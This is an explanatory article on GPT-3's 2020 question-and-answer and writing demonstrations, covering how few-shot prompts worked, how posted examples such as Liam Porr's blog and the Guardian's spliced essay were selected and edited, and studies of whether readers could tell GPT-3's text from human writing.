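# GPT-3's public question-and-answer demonstrations in 2020: fluent text and unreliable answers

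## What GPT-3 was and how it was made to answer questions

GPT-3 (Generative Pre-trained Transformer 3) is a language model, a program trained to predict which piece of text comes next. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper on 28 May 2020 and let selected people use it over the internet from 11 June. They gave it questions, essay titles and the openings of stories, and posted the results they found striking. Most of the public knew the model only from these posts. The text usually read as if a competent person had written it. The answers were often right, often wrong, and occasionally absurd, including one that the sun has one eye.

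### Predicting the next piece of text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes it as a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A filtered part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60% of the mix of training text, and web pages collected by following links made up another 22%. The rest was books and English-language Wikipedia.

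Training ran through about 300 billion tokens of this text. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. At each position, the network guessed the next token, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody marked statements in the text as true or false or rewarded the program for being helpful. The network still learned facts, because linking "40th president" with "Reagan" helped it predict many web pages.

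The trained network takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps to write more. The text a person supplies is called the prompt, and a continuation produced this way is called a sample. The network's input holds at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. In 2020, GPT-3 had no web search or memory of earlier sessions.

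In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), Arram Sabeti, an early user, described experiments that included asking GPT-3 who the 40th president of the United States was. The prompt was a list of questions and answers, with the new question at the bottom after "Q:" and "A:" at the start of the next line. The network assigned probabilities to what might follow that "A:". The most probable first word was "Ronald", while "George" had a probability of 5.87%. The software added "Ronald" to the text and ran the network again, and "Reagan" came next.

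After "Reagan", the most likely continuation is a new line with another "Q:" and another question, because the document has followed that pattern so far. If left running, the program would write the next question itself and then answer it. Users prevented this with a stop sequence, a string such as "Q:" that made the software stop when the model generated it. Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020) explains that without a stop sequence, the text ran on to a length limit (64 tokens by default) and often ended mid-sentence.

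Sabeti had set the temperature to 0, so the software always chose the most probable token. Above 0, it picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities. At temperature 1, it uses those probabilities unchanged, so about one sample in seventeen would have begun with "George" and presumably gone on to name a Bush or Washington in the same tone.

A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to one. In another of Sabeti's trials, which used a nonsense question, the most likely first word had a probability of 35.91% and began a refusal to answer. The next most likely had a probability of 17.50% and began an answer. The ratio between them was about 2 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 turns that into roughly 4 to 1, and 0.25 into roughly 18 to 1. At 0 the second word never appears. A single posted reply is therefore weak evidence about what the model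 would usually write, unless the person who posted it also gave the prompt and the temperature.

### Making a conversation out of a document

The GPT-3 that people used in the summer of 2020 was a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions or be truthful. This made it strange to talk to. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) partly attributes the problems to the training goal, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to carry out a user's task safely.

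OpenAI published an example in which it gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, all for a six-year-old. This was useless as a reply but a fairly sensible guess at how a document might continue, because a line like that could easily come from a list of writing exercises. OpenAI compared this with the output of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it had trained further on answers written by people and on people's rankings of the model's outputs. InstructGPT produced a short explanation about people going to the moon and taking pictures.

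To get an answer from the base model, a user had to write text that an answer would naturally follow. This was usually a few-shot prompt, which contains a few worked examples of the task. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the input. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so the examples affected the output only as part of the text to be continued.

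For questions and answers, the document was a script with lines that began "Q:" and "A:". The apparent dialogue was a single text that the user and the program took turns extending, and at every turn the software passed the whole text through the network again. OpenAI's Playground, the web page where most early users tried the model, hid some of this. It offered ready-made prompts, including one for questions and answers, and could insert the prefixes automatically, so the user typed a question and a reply appeared underneath.

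The software developer Kevin Lacker used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt and printed it in full in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). It has five questions, with answers that a person wrote:

- life expectancy in the United States (78 years)
- the president in 1955 (Dwight D. Eisenhower)
- the party "he" belonged to (Republican)
- the president before George W. Bush (Bill Clinton)
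- the winner of the 1995 World Series (the Atlanta Braves)

Lacker notes that the prompt is there to establish the format and that its facts don't matter. Its five examples also establish a style of answering. Each answer is a full sentence that repeats the words of its question, such as "Bill Clinton was president of the United States before George W. Bush." GPT-3's replies followed the same pattern, which is one reason even its silliest answers sound deliberate. The examples also include a follow-up, since the third question makes sense only after the second.

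Most importantly, all five questions in the prompt are answerable and are answered correctly. None of the replies is "I don't know" or an objection to the question. The most likely text to follow a sixth question is therefore another direct answer, whatever the question is. Lacker acknowledged that the prompt contained no nonsense questions and that a different prompt could change the model's behaviour drastically.

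Later prompts included an example of how to respond to a nonsense question. The prompt used with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions that many people get wrong, begins with nearly the same three questions. It then asks for the square root of banana and gives the answer "I have no comment."

### Who could use the model, and when

On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a service that lets other people's programs send text to GPT-3 on the company's computers and get a continuation back. OpenAI never put the model up for download. The API began as a private beta, in which people asked for access and OpenAI decided who got it. The company gave three reasons for keeping the model on its own machines: selling access would help pay for research, the model was too large for most organisations to run, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the service but could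 not recall a published model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* adds that the beta was free for the first two months and open only to "qualified customers".

Little happened in public for the first few weeks, but demonstrations spread in mid-July as OpenAI sent out more invitations. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, published in MIT Technology Review that month, describes the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected people who had requested it. A post by the developer Sharif Shameem, in which GPT-3 wrote working code for web pages from plain descriptions, spread widely, and many others followed. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta*, from 20 July, mentions an essay, a search engine and a plug-in for design software. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the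 day before that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much."

People without an invitation could still reach the model through products that invited developers had built:

- Learn From Anyone, which McKay Wrigley put together in three hours, simulated conversations with historical figures.
- Philosopher AI, a website by Murat Ayfer, returned a short essay on whatever question or topic the visitor typed.
- AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, wrote the next passage of a story after each of the player's moves.
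- Project December, by the game designer Jason Rohrer, offered typed chats with several artificial characters.

Products like these generally put the visitor's words inside their own prompt, which the visitor did not see. Someone with an API account could change the prompt and the temperature, run a question twenty times, and look up the probability of each word. A visitor to Philosopher AI could only ask again, and someone reading a post on Twitter could see only what had been posted.

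OpenAI's programme for academics started with what the company called "a very limited number" of them, while tens of thousands had applied by September. OpenAI did not give access to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of language models who wanted to test GPT-3. Developers with access needed a second approval from OpenAI before launching a product, and the company was most wary of applications that let users generate any text they liked.

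On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). The deal did not change anything for people who were using the API or waiting for access. Use grew quickly. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on the model and it produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

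The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) opened the API to developers in "supported countries". AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) lists Cuba, Iran and Russia among the excluded countries. By then, almost a year and a half after the first invitations, the demonstrations of 2020 had already formed people's opinions of GPT-3. In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, so newcomers who sent a question without choosing a model no longer got the base model.

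ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. It was free, and users didn't have to write prompts in the form of a script. OpenAI (2022) had trained a newer model, from a series it called GPT-3.5, on conversations in which people wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. It then had people rank alternative replies and trained the model towards the ones they preferred. The company said that ChatGPT could challenge a mistaken premise, but warned that it still sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Anyone who typed one of the famous 2020 questions into ChatGPT was therefore testing a different model that had been trained differently, so a good answer doesn't show that the original exchange was an unfair test of GPT-3.

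### Fluency and reliability, demonstrations and tests

Arguments about the 2020 examples often confused fluency with reliability. Fluency is how much a text reads as if a competent person wrote it, whether or not it is true. Reliability is how often the answers are correct over a stated range of questions, including how often the model declines to answer when it should. The range matters because a program can be excellent on capital cities and very poor at arithmetic.

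A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. *TruthfulQA* therefore scores truth and informativeness separately. The answer "I have no comment" always gets full marks for truth. For informativeness, it gets 1.0 if the question has no answer, such as who won the 2032 presidential election, and 0.1 if it has one.

A demonstration is output that someone shows others to convey what a model can do. Twilio's guide opens with one, in which the author gave GPT-3 the first paragraph of its own Wikipedia article and let it write two more. The author printed these unedited as evidence that GPT-3's writing was hard to tell from a person's. "Impressive, right?" the author asks, and the paragraphs are impressive as prose. They have the even, slightly dull tone of a technical encyclopedia.

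They also state that GPT-3 consists of an encoder and a decoder, the two halves of the original transformer design, when it has only a decoder. They give the size of its training text as "over 1 billion words", which is hundreds of times too low. A reader could not detect these errors from the style and would have to know the facts already. The guide does not mention the errors.

A test fixes the questions and the marking in advance and counts every answer. TriviaQA is a large collection of trivia questions with known answers, and Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 got 71.2% of them right with a few-shot prompt. That figure accounts for the misses, which a set of posted exchanges may leave out. But TriviaQA covers only part of reliability as defined above, because all its questions have answers and a model lost nothing by always guessing.

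## How the public examples were selected and edited

People selected and sometimes edited the GPT-3 examples that appeared on Twitter. Somebody decided what to ask, wrote the prompt, ran it a number of times, kept one sample, perhaps corrected or cut it, and posted it. Readers then chose whether to share it. Any of these steps can make a model look better than its ordinary output, or worse if the person is looking for failures, and the finished post rarely shows how much each step contributed. People in the industry knew this at the time. Chen and Chokshi (2020), in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, discussed the poems, press releases, screenplays and web designs then circulating, and Chokshi pointed out that they were "all cherry-picked".

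### From the question to the share

The choice of question mattered because GPT-3 was much better at some kinds of writing than others. Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent part of July 2020 publishing GPT-3's articles on a blog without telling readers that a model had written them. He chose self-help as the subject. In *What does it mean when a computer can write about our problems* (2020), Porr explains that GPT-3 was great at "beautiful language that touches emotion" and not at "hard logic and rational thinking". A self-help essay also contains very little that a reader could look up, so it probably went better than an explanation of tax law would have.

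Prompts could also supply much of an example's content. On 18 July the programmer Manuel Araoz published an article titled "OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin", and revealed partway down that GPT-3 had written it. His prompt was a copy of his website's front page. It had a short biography that mentioned Buenos Aires and cryptocurrencies, then the date, the title, some tags, and a summary that announced "my early experiments" with GPT-3 and compared its potential to that of blockchain technology. The prompt therefore gave GPT-3 the topic, the author's persona and the main claim.

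Araoz printed this prompt, so his readers could see how much he had supplied, but many others didn't print theirs. Max Woolf, who had built widely shared software for generating text with earlier models, complained in July that demonstrations on social media often hid the prompt, which gave them a certain mystique. A viewer who watches someone type a description and get a working web page can't tell whether the prompt held two worked examples or twenty, or how closely they resembled the request. Woolf also found that viewers commonly assumed someone had trained the model on new data for each demonstration, which is an easy mistake to make when the prompt is hidden.

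Araoz ran his prompt several times, fewer than ten by his count, until the style "somewhat matched" his own. The article he kept reads like a technology blogger's work, but it describes a month of Bitcoin forum experiments that never took place and falsely states that OpenAI had released GPT-3 as open source. Brown and colleagues had a program select the outputs for their own experiment with generated news articles, so that nobody could choose the best ones.

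Editing ranged from almost nothing to a great deal. Araoz changed only spacing and formatting. Porr tried to leave his posts alone, but admits in a footnote to occasional small changes where the original words "would have been dead giveaways". He fixed some grammatical errors and, once, corrected a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had credited to Emerson. These edits changed few words, but a misattributed quotation is the kind of mistake that makes fluent text unreliable, and anyone who judged GPT-3 by the corrected post would have missed it.

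People also withheld offensive outputs. OpenAI's web page for the model asked users to exercise judgement before posting outputs on social media, because the company did not filter them. Woolf had GPT-3 imitate a well-known and rather edgy Twitter account, got a good deal of racism and sexism, and spent "enormous amounts of time" cleaning it up. There was a decent reason to withhold such text, but it meant that the public saw less of the model's most offensive output than its users did.

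Arram Sabeti, whose experiments with nonsense questions appear above, was unusually open about what he posted. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, he ran four slightly different prompts and printed the first five story openings from each, with no cherry-picking, "unlike most of my other GPT-3 posts". There was still a little selection. In 4 of 24 tries, GPT-3 produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. Sabeti presumably replaced these four to get his twenty openings, but he reported them, so readers can include them in the count.

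Readers made the last selection by choosing what to share, and nobody controlled that step. According to Woolf, there was little excitement in the weeks after the announcement beyond a few blogs, including Kevin Lacker's. Lacker had posted GPT-3's silliest answers along with the good ones. The hype started with Sharif Shameem's post about GPT-3 writing code, which showed only a successful example and caught the attention of venture capitalists.

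### How much a good example proves

Woolf fed GPT-3 his own tweets, had it write more, and judged 30–40% of the results usable as jokes, compared with 5–10% for GPT-2, the much smaller model OpenAI had introduced in 2019. He called this a massive improvement, but warned that showcases of generated text unintentionally give the impression that all of the output is that good. He thought a failure rate of 60–70% was plainly unsuitable for a finished product. If a piece of a web page takes several seconds to generate and needs three tries on average, a programmer might do better to write it by hand.

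Woolf's estimates can be used to judge how much evidence a single posted example provides about a model's usual output. If p is the share of a model's samples that are good, the chance that n samples are all bad is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one good sample is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses the midpoints of his ranges for p, 35% for GPT-3 and 7.5% for GPT-2.

| Number of tries | Chance of a good sample, GPT-3 | Chance of a good sample, GPT-2 | Ratio |
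| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 7.5% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 73% | 21% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 97% | 46% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

The ratio measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose a reader sees one good tweet and wants to know whether the model that wrote it is as good as GPT-3 or only as good as GPT-2. If the tweet was the model's first output, it favours the better model by 4.7 to 1. If someone generated eight and posted a good one, it favours the better model by only about 2 to 1, because the weaker model would have produced something postable nearly half the time. After thirty tries, the tweet provides almost no evidence. People usually didn't say how many tries they had made, so readers couldn't tell which row of the table applied.

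Publishing the failures would have helped readers judge the model far more than publishing a more impressive success. If someone posts all eight samples and three are good, the evidence favours the 35% model over the 7.5% model by about 17 to 1. If they post only one good sample from the same eight, the ratio is the 2 to 1 given above.

All of this assumes that the samples are independent and equally likely to be good. That assumption is reasonable for repeated runs of one prompt at a temperature above 0. It fails at temperature 0, where the seven extra tries add nothing.

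Differences between prompts affect the calculation more. If half of all prompts give good samples 70% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 35%, but eight tries with a randomly chosen prompt produce at least one good sample about 50% of the time instead of 97%. Early users constantly got around this by abandoning bad prompts and writing new ones. Those abandoned prompts also count as tries, and they are even less likely to appear in the finished post.

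Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3*, a long collection of poems and parodies that Branwen began generating in June 2020, gives a second estimate. Branwen read 50–100 poems from the largest GPT-2 model to find one worth selecting, compared with about five from GPT-3, and maybe as few as three. The share worth selecting was therefore 1–2% for GPT-2 and 20–33% for GPT-3, at least a tenfold gap and larger than the one Woolf found. Branwen adds that the GPT-3 figure applies "once the prompt is dialed in", so it leaves out the work of finding a good prompt.

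Each estimate is one person's rough impression, based on taste. Jokes and poems don't have to be true, so the estimates don't measure how often GPT-3 answered factual questions correctly. But two people who had generated a great deal of text with both models agreed that GPT-3 was several times better, and that most of its output still wasn't worth showing. Someone scrolling through Twitter in July could easily have learned about the improvement without learning how much of the output was poor.

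### Porr's blog on Hacker News

Porr did not have access to GPT-3 when he started his blog, so he found a PhD student who did and messaged the student prompts and changes to the settings. For each post, Porr wrote a title and an introduction and added a photo, and GPT-3 generated several versions of the rest. According to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020), he chose the best version and pasted it into the blog, under the pen name Adolos, with very little editing. Porr recalled that getting from the idea to a viral post took perhaps a couple of hours.

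The first post on Porr's blog *Nothing but Words*, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached number one on Hacker News, a forum where people in technology vote on links, and collected 198 points and 71 comments. More articles followed in late July, including "The reading habits of successful people" and "The link between exercise and productivity" (Porr, 2020). On 3 August Porr ended the experiment with a post called "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics".

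Porr reported over 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers. He wrote that "only ONE PERSON" had noticed that GPT-3 was the author, but corrected this a few paragraphs later. He explained that only one person had contacted him to ask, but several commenters on Hacker News had also guessed, and other users had downvoted their comments. He concluded that readers had enjoyed the writing enough to rank it above dozens of articles by people.

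The votes are weaker evidence for this than they look. TechTalks found 22 comment threads in the discussion, and only one endorsed the article's points. In most of the others, people described their own trouble being productive, and some argued about the title, which Porr had written. Hacker News users can vote for a link because they think the topic is worth discussing, and the 26,000 visitors clicked on Porr's headline before they read any of GPT-3's text. None of these numbers measures how many people finished the article or what they thought of it.

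Porr's readers also saw the best of his material. TechTalks judged the other posts visibly worse than the famous one. In one, the narrator moves from the difficulty of writing new posts to a friend's time in a Marine boot camp, then to the narrator's own, and then to business. The other posts got very few shares. So the article that persuaded people GPT-3 could pass for a blogger had been selected twice, first by Porr from several samples and then by the forum's users from among the posts.

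It's also unclear how much of the famous post GPT-3 wrote. Laura Smith's 2021 article in *California* magazine quotes a passage from it that begins "In order to get something done, maybe we need to think less." GPT-3 may have written that sentence, or it may come from the introduction that Porr supplied. TechTalks asked for the details that would settle such questions: the length of each introduction, the randomness setting and the length of the response. Somebody else with access to GPT-3 could then run the same prompts and compare the results.

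TechTalks also suspected, on what seems to be weaker evidence, that a human had tampered with a post containing the words "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another". It reasoned that GPT-3 had no information about where its text would appear. But the prompt was the title and opening of a blog post, and the training text included many blogs, so a sentence about "this blog" is a likely continuation. GPT-3 did the same on a larger scale in Araoz's article, where it invented a whole history of forum posts for its supposed author.

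The experiment shows only that GPT-3 could fill out an article that most people skimming a busy forum did not challenge, when a person wrote the title and introduction, the subject was forgiving, and there were several samples to choose from. That was new in 2020, and Porr was right to find it striking. His larger conclusion, that people liked the writing, needed evidence about the text itself.

### The Guardian essay of 8 September 2020

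The blog led to the most widely read GPT-3 text of the year. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, had read a bedtime story written by an AI and wanted to commission an AI-written opinion piece. She worked with Porr, who could now run GPT-3 for her. Three days after the essay came out, Tobitt (2020) interviewed her for the trade magazine Press Gazette in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*.

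Hinton and Wagemans print the full two-part prompt in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?* One part was an introduction for GPT-3 to continue. It opens "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence," then cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and promises to convince the reader not to worry. The other part was a brief for a short opinion piece of around 500 words, in simple language, on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". The brief also included an argument, that AI makes life easier and safer, and an example, that self-driving cars will make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people.

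GPT-3 was therefore given a narrator, a thesis, an opponent to answer and a reason. The published essay also included some of the supplied sentences, which are easy to mistake for GPT-3's own. Smith's article attributes the lines about Hawking and not worrying to "the robotic author", though people at the Guardian had written them with Porr.

Porr generated eight outputs because the quality varied. The editors took the parts they found most thought-provoking, cut lines and paragraphs, changed the order in places, and joined the pieces. The result had seventeen paragraphs and a little over 1,100 words, about twice the 500 words requested. TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why* puts the raw material at 4,000 words, which would mean the editors kept just over a quarter. That total seems to come from multiplying 500 words by eight, but GPT-3 did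 not keep to the word limit, so the true fraction is unknown.

The Guardian published the essay on 8 September under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" In a note at the bottom, the newspaper gave the instructions and the introduction, disclosed that there had been eight outputs, and described how it had cut and rearranged them. By 11 September the piece had been among the site's ten most-read articles, and people had shared it more than 46,000 times. The following week, shares passed 58,000.

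The closing note gave more information than most GPT-3 demonstrations that summer, which omitted both the prompt and the number of tries. But because it came at the end, a person who shared the article for its headline would not see it. Charlie Beckett, who directs a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt it was odd to leave this information until the end. He thought the essay was a reasonable piece of journalism, with "more human than robot errors".

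In the note, the editors wrote that editing GPT-3 was "no different to editing a human op-ed" and took less time than many. They said they could have run any one of the eight essays whole but wanted to capture GPT-3's different styles and registers. Fontanella-Khan similarly told Tobitt that publishing one output would have lost the variety and publishing all eight seemed too much. She said picking the most interesting arguments is "what we do with human writers", and she considered the result representative of GPT-3's best outputs.

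On the day the Guardian published the article, The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the newspaper had shown neither the full original outputs nor its edits, which made it hard to judge whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved more credit. The science writer Martin Robbins likened the method to cutting lines from spam emails, pasting them together and claiming the spammers had written *Hamlet*. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, said it would have been interesting to see the eight essays themselves.

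The comparison with human writers also drew objections. TechTalks' author had worked with many publications, and none had asked for eight versions of an article in order to pick the best parts. Brent Bailey, a technologist and researcher, wondered why the Guardian hadn't run the eight essays as a series if each was good enough to print, and suspected that they weren't (*A Robot Didn't Write This Article*). But a researcher writing for RMIT, a university in Melbourne, thought the editors' description "sounds about right", because it matched the researcher's own experience of using GPT-2 to write lyrics for a song contest.

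The comparison with editing an ordinary column describes what editors do reasonably well, but it doesn't justify the headline, "A robot wrote this entire article." People read this article to find out what a computer program could write, so each cut and each join changed the evidence. Moving sentences makes little difference to readers of an ordinary column, who want a good argument. The headline was also literally false, because people had written some of the article's sentences.

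Fontanella-Khan's claim that the piece represents GPT-3's best outputs is true of the individual passages but not of the essay as a whole. If the editors only cut and rearranged text, as they wrote, then GPT-3 produced every surviving passage except the supplied introduction, regardless of what they discarded. But an essay also has to hold together from start to finish, and the editors were partly responsible for the order and transitions.

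Splicing is also a far stronger filter than choosing the best of eight essays. Suppose, for illustration, that each paragraph GPT-3 writes has an even chance of being good, and that an essay needs ten good paragraphs. A single output would be good throughout about once in a thousand tries, and the chance of at least one such output among eight is still under 1%. But an editor who can fill each of the ten places from any of the eight outputs would succeed about 96% of the time. Real paragraphs aren't independent or interchangeable, so the real gap would be smaller, but still large enough that a good spliced essay is weak evidence that any of the originals was good.

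The claim that any of the eight essays could have run whole was the one that most needed checking against the raw outputs, and the Guardian soon provided some evidence against it. A follow-up article that week described problems with the outputs, including random lists of the kind found on the internet, and reproduced one output in full. Hinton and Wagemans thought this one clearly could not have passed as a normal opinion piece. They called the statements about running one unedited and about the time saved "very questionable". One output doesn't show what the other seven were like, and only the editors know how long they spent, so the claim about time may be true. In *A Robot Wrote This Entire Article*, a November 2022 message to a mailing list for digital humanities scholars, Gloning (2022) still wished that someone had documented all eight essays alongside the published version.

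Hinton and Wagemans, who study argumentation, could still analyse the spliced essay because they examined individual arguments, each contained in its own paragraph and not dependent on the rest. Nine of the seventeen paragraphs contained a discernible argument, with some repetition, and they analysed five in detail. The arguments were of various types and followed familiar patterns of human reasoning, but they had obvious weaknesses. The editors had chosen these passages from eight outputs for being thought-provoking and varied in tone, not for the soundness of their reasoning.

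## Fluency and accuracy as measured

People had selected or edited the GPT-3 text in the blog posts and essays of 2020, so it didn't show what the model wrote on an ordinary run. To test more typical output, researchers mixed GPT-3's texts with texts by people, without picking the best samples, and asked readers who had written each one. Readers answered correctly about as often as they would have by guessing. Accuracy varied with the task. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition problem right but only about a tenth of the five-digit ones, and it scored between 30% and 71% on general knowledge, depending on the source of the questions.

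### Telling GPT-3's news articles from real ones

Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and their subtitles from newser.com articles published in early 2020. They put three older news articles in the prompt, because without them GPT-3 often continued a headline with replies, as if it were a tweet. The model generated five articles of around 200 words for each headline, and a program kept the one closest in length to the real article.

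About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. Each person read 25 articles, roughly half of them by journalists, and rated how likely it was that a machine had written each one. They were told not to look anything up.

To check that people were trying, the researchers gave another group deliberately bad articles. These came from a model about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, with extra randomness and no example articles in its prompt. That group was right 86% of the time, compared with 52% for the group that read GPT-3's articles. The 95% confidence interval for the GPT-3 group was 49% to 54%, so these readers may have been unable to tell the difference. Accuracy generally fell as the models grew, from 76% for the smallest ordinary model to 55% for one with 13 billion parameters, even though people spent longer on the larger models' articles.

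Because 200 words give readers little to judge, the researchers ran a smaller study with 12 Reuters stories and GPT-3 articles of about 500 words. They added comprehension questions and showed each article in three stages to encourage closer reading. Accuracy was 52% for GPT-3, as before, and 88% for the deliberately bad model.

Detection rates varied widely between articles. The GPT-3 article that readers found easiest to spot was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo. In it, the television host Megyn Kelly tells him "You can change your mind" three times in a row. Even so, only 61% of readers who gave an opinion thought a machine had written it.

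### The article that 12% identified

At the other end, only 12% of readers attributed an article about the United Methodist Church to a machine. Each article went to half of the participants, so 12% is about four people. This was also the most extreme of 25 results, so a repeat of the study would probably have given a less striking figure. The article is still useful to check because readers found it the most convincing.

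Journalists wrote the headline, "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", and the subtitle, which said that opponents of gay marriage would form their own denomination, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The real event was a proposal that 16 bishops and other church leaders released on 3 January 2020, as UM News' *Diverse leaders' group offers separation plan* reported.

| What GPT-3 wrote | What happened |
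| --- | --- |
| The church agreed to split after two days of intense debate. | The group reached its proposal after months of talks, and the church's General Conference had yet to vote on it. |
| The "annual General Conference in May" voted for stricter rules on gay clergy and same-sex weddings. | A special session did this in February 2019. The General Conference normally meets every four years. |
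| Opponents of the stricter rules planned to leave and form the "Christian Methodist denomination". | Supporters of the stricter rules planned to leave. The church that traditionalists founded in 2022 is the Global Methodist Church. |
| In 1968, about 10% of members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. | In 1968, that church merged with the Methodist Church, and the merger created the United Methodist Church. |

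Some of GPT-3's article is right. Delegates had voted to tighten the rules, the church had been losing members in the United States, and the figure of 12.5 million members is close to the 13 million that UM News gave. The headline also partly explains the first error, since "agree" was already too strong. CBS News' *United Methodist Church proposes split over LGBTQ impasse* was more accurate and explained that the plan still needed a vote in May. But GPT-3 described the merger that created the church as a split, and then called the new split the second in its history. A passage about a 2016 dispute over transgender clergy between a "North Pacific" and a "South Pacific" conference also appears to be invented.

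Few of the participants probably knew much Methodist history, and they weren't allowed to look it up. But an attentive reader could have noticed one of the errors, because the article contradicts itself. In the subtitle and first sentence, the new denomination is the conservative one, but a few lines later the other side is leaving to form it. The article also cites The Washington Post three times, with short quotations. GPT-3 had no access to the Post's coverage of the proposal, so it almost certainly made these up, but they look like the attributions in a real news summary.

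If readers had been unable to tell and had guessed, about half would have chosen "machine", rather than 12%. Nearly all of them took something in this article as a sign of a human author. Brown and colleagues point out that accuracy could fall below 50% if a model's texts were consistently more impressive than people's, and many of their participants scored below 50%.

### Stories, recipes and trained judges

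OpenAI ran that study on its own model, with news articles only. Clark, August and colleagues repeated the exercise independently in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), using stories, local news and recipes. In each category, they collected 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-3, did the same with GPT-2, and cut every text off soon after 100 words. For each category and model, 130 people recruited online rated five texts each.

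Readers identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2's texts and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3's. Their accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

In the GPT-3 experiments, judges guessed "human" about two thirds of the time, although humans had written only half of the texts. Someone who guessed "human" that often regardless of the text would be right about two thirds of the human texts and one third of the machine's, or 50% overall. The judges came close to this pattern, identifying only about 36% of GPT-3's texts. They were also as confident as the people who had read GPT-2's texts, with both groups choosing "definitely" over "possibly" in about half of their answers.

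The researchers sorted 150 of the explanations that judges had to give for their ratings. Nearly twice as many comments concerned form, such as spelling and tone, as concerned meaning. Judges drew opposite conclusions from the same features, such as spelling mistakes, which some took as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine. One judge read GPT-3's story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and decided that a machine wouldn't understand such a wish. GPT-3 could write about that wish without understanding family life, because it was trained on a great many stories about people who miss home.

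The researchers then tried to train new judges in three ways:

- Written advice to watch for repetition and factual errors, and to ignore grammar and style, gave 52% accuracy.
- Three practice texts with the answers explained gave 55%.
- Three pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-3 from the same opening, gave 53%.

Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and that difference was not significant within any single category. People also paid more attention to content after the practice texts, as the share of comments about it doubled to 50%. They became more confident too. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to about 65%, while accuracy rose by five points.

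In 2020 and 2021, ordinary readers could not reliably pick out GPT-3's short texts, and a few minutes of practice barely helped. Both studies used standalone passages, and neither let readers ask the author questions. The studies also didn't test whether readers believed what they read.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a person and a machine by typed message and has to decide which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave their judges five minutes with both at once. Judges took GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, for the person 73% of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without the persona.

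The persona added nothing to what GPT-4.5 knew, so the 37-point gap must come from how it wrote. This fits the reasons the judges gave, which were more about style than knowledge. The experiment also included ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. ELIZA won 23% of the time, slightly more than the 21% for GPT-4o without a persona, even though GPT-4o could answer far more questions correctly.

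*AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the study appeared in the journal PNAS on 19 May 2026 and that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones told his university that well-prompted models can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" as people. A model can do better on this test by being less accurate, because a chat partner who instantly gives the correct date of an obscure treaty sounds like a machine.

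Other researchers dispute how much such results mean. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises an earlier large online experiment for using a very simple version of the test, on which people do badly. It also argues that a machine should never win more than 50% of the time, because a perfect imitation would leave the judge guessing. A win rate of 73% therefore shows that the judges were wrong about how people and machines write, much like the readers of the Methodist article.

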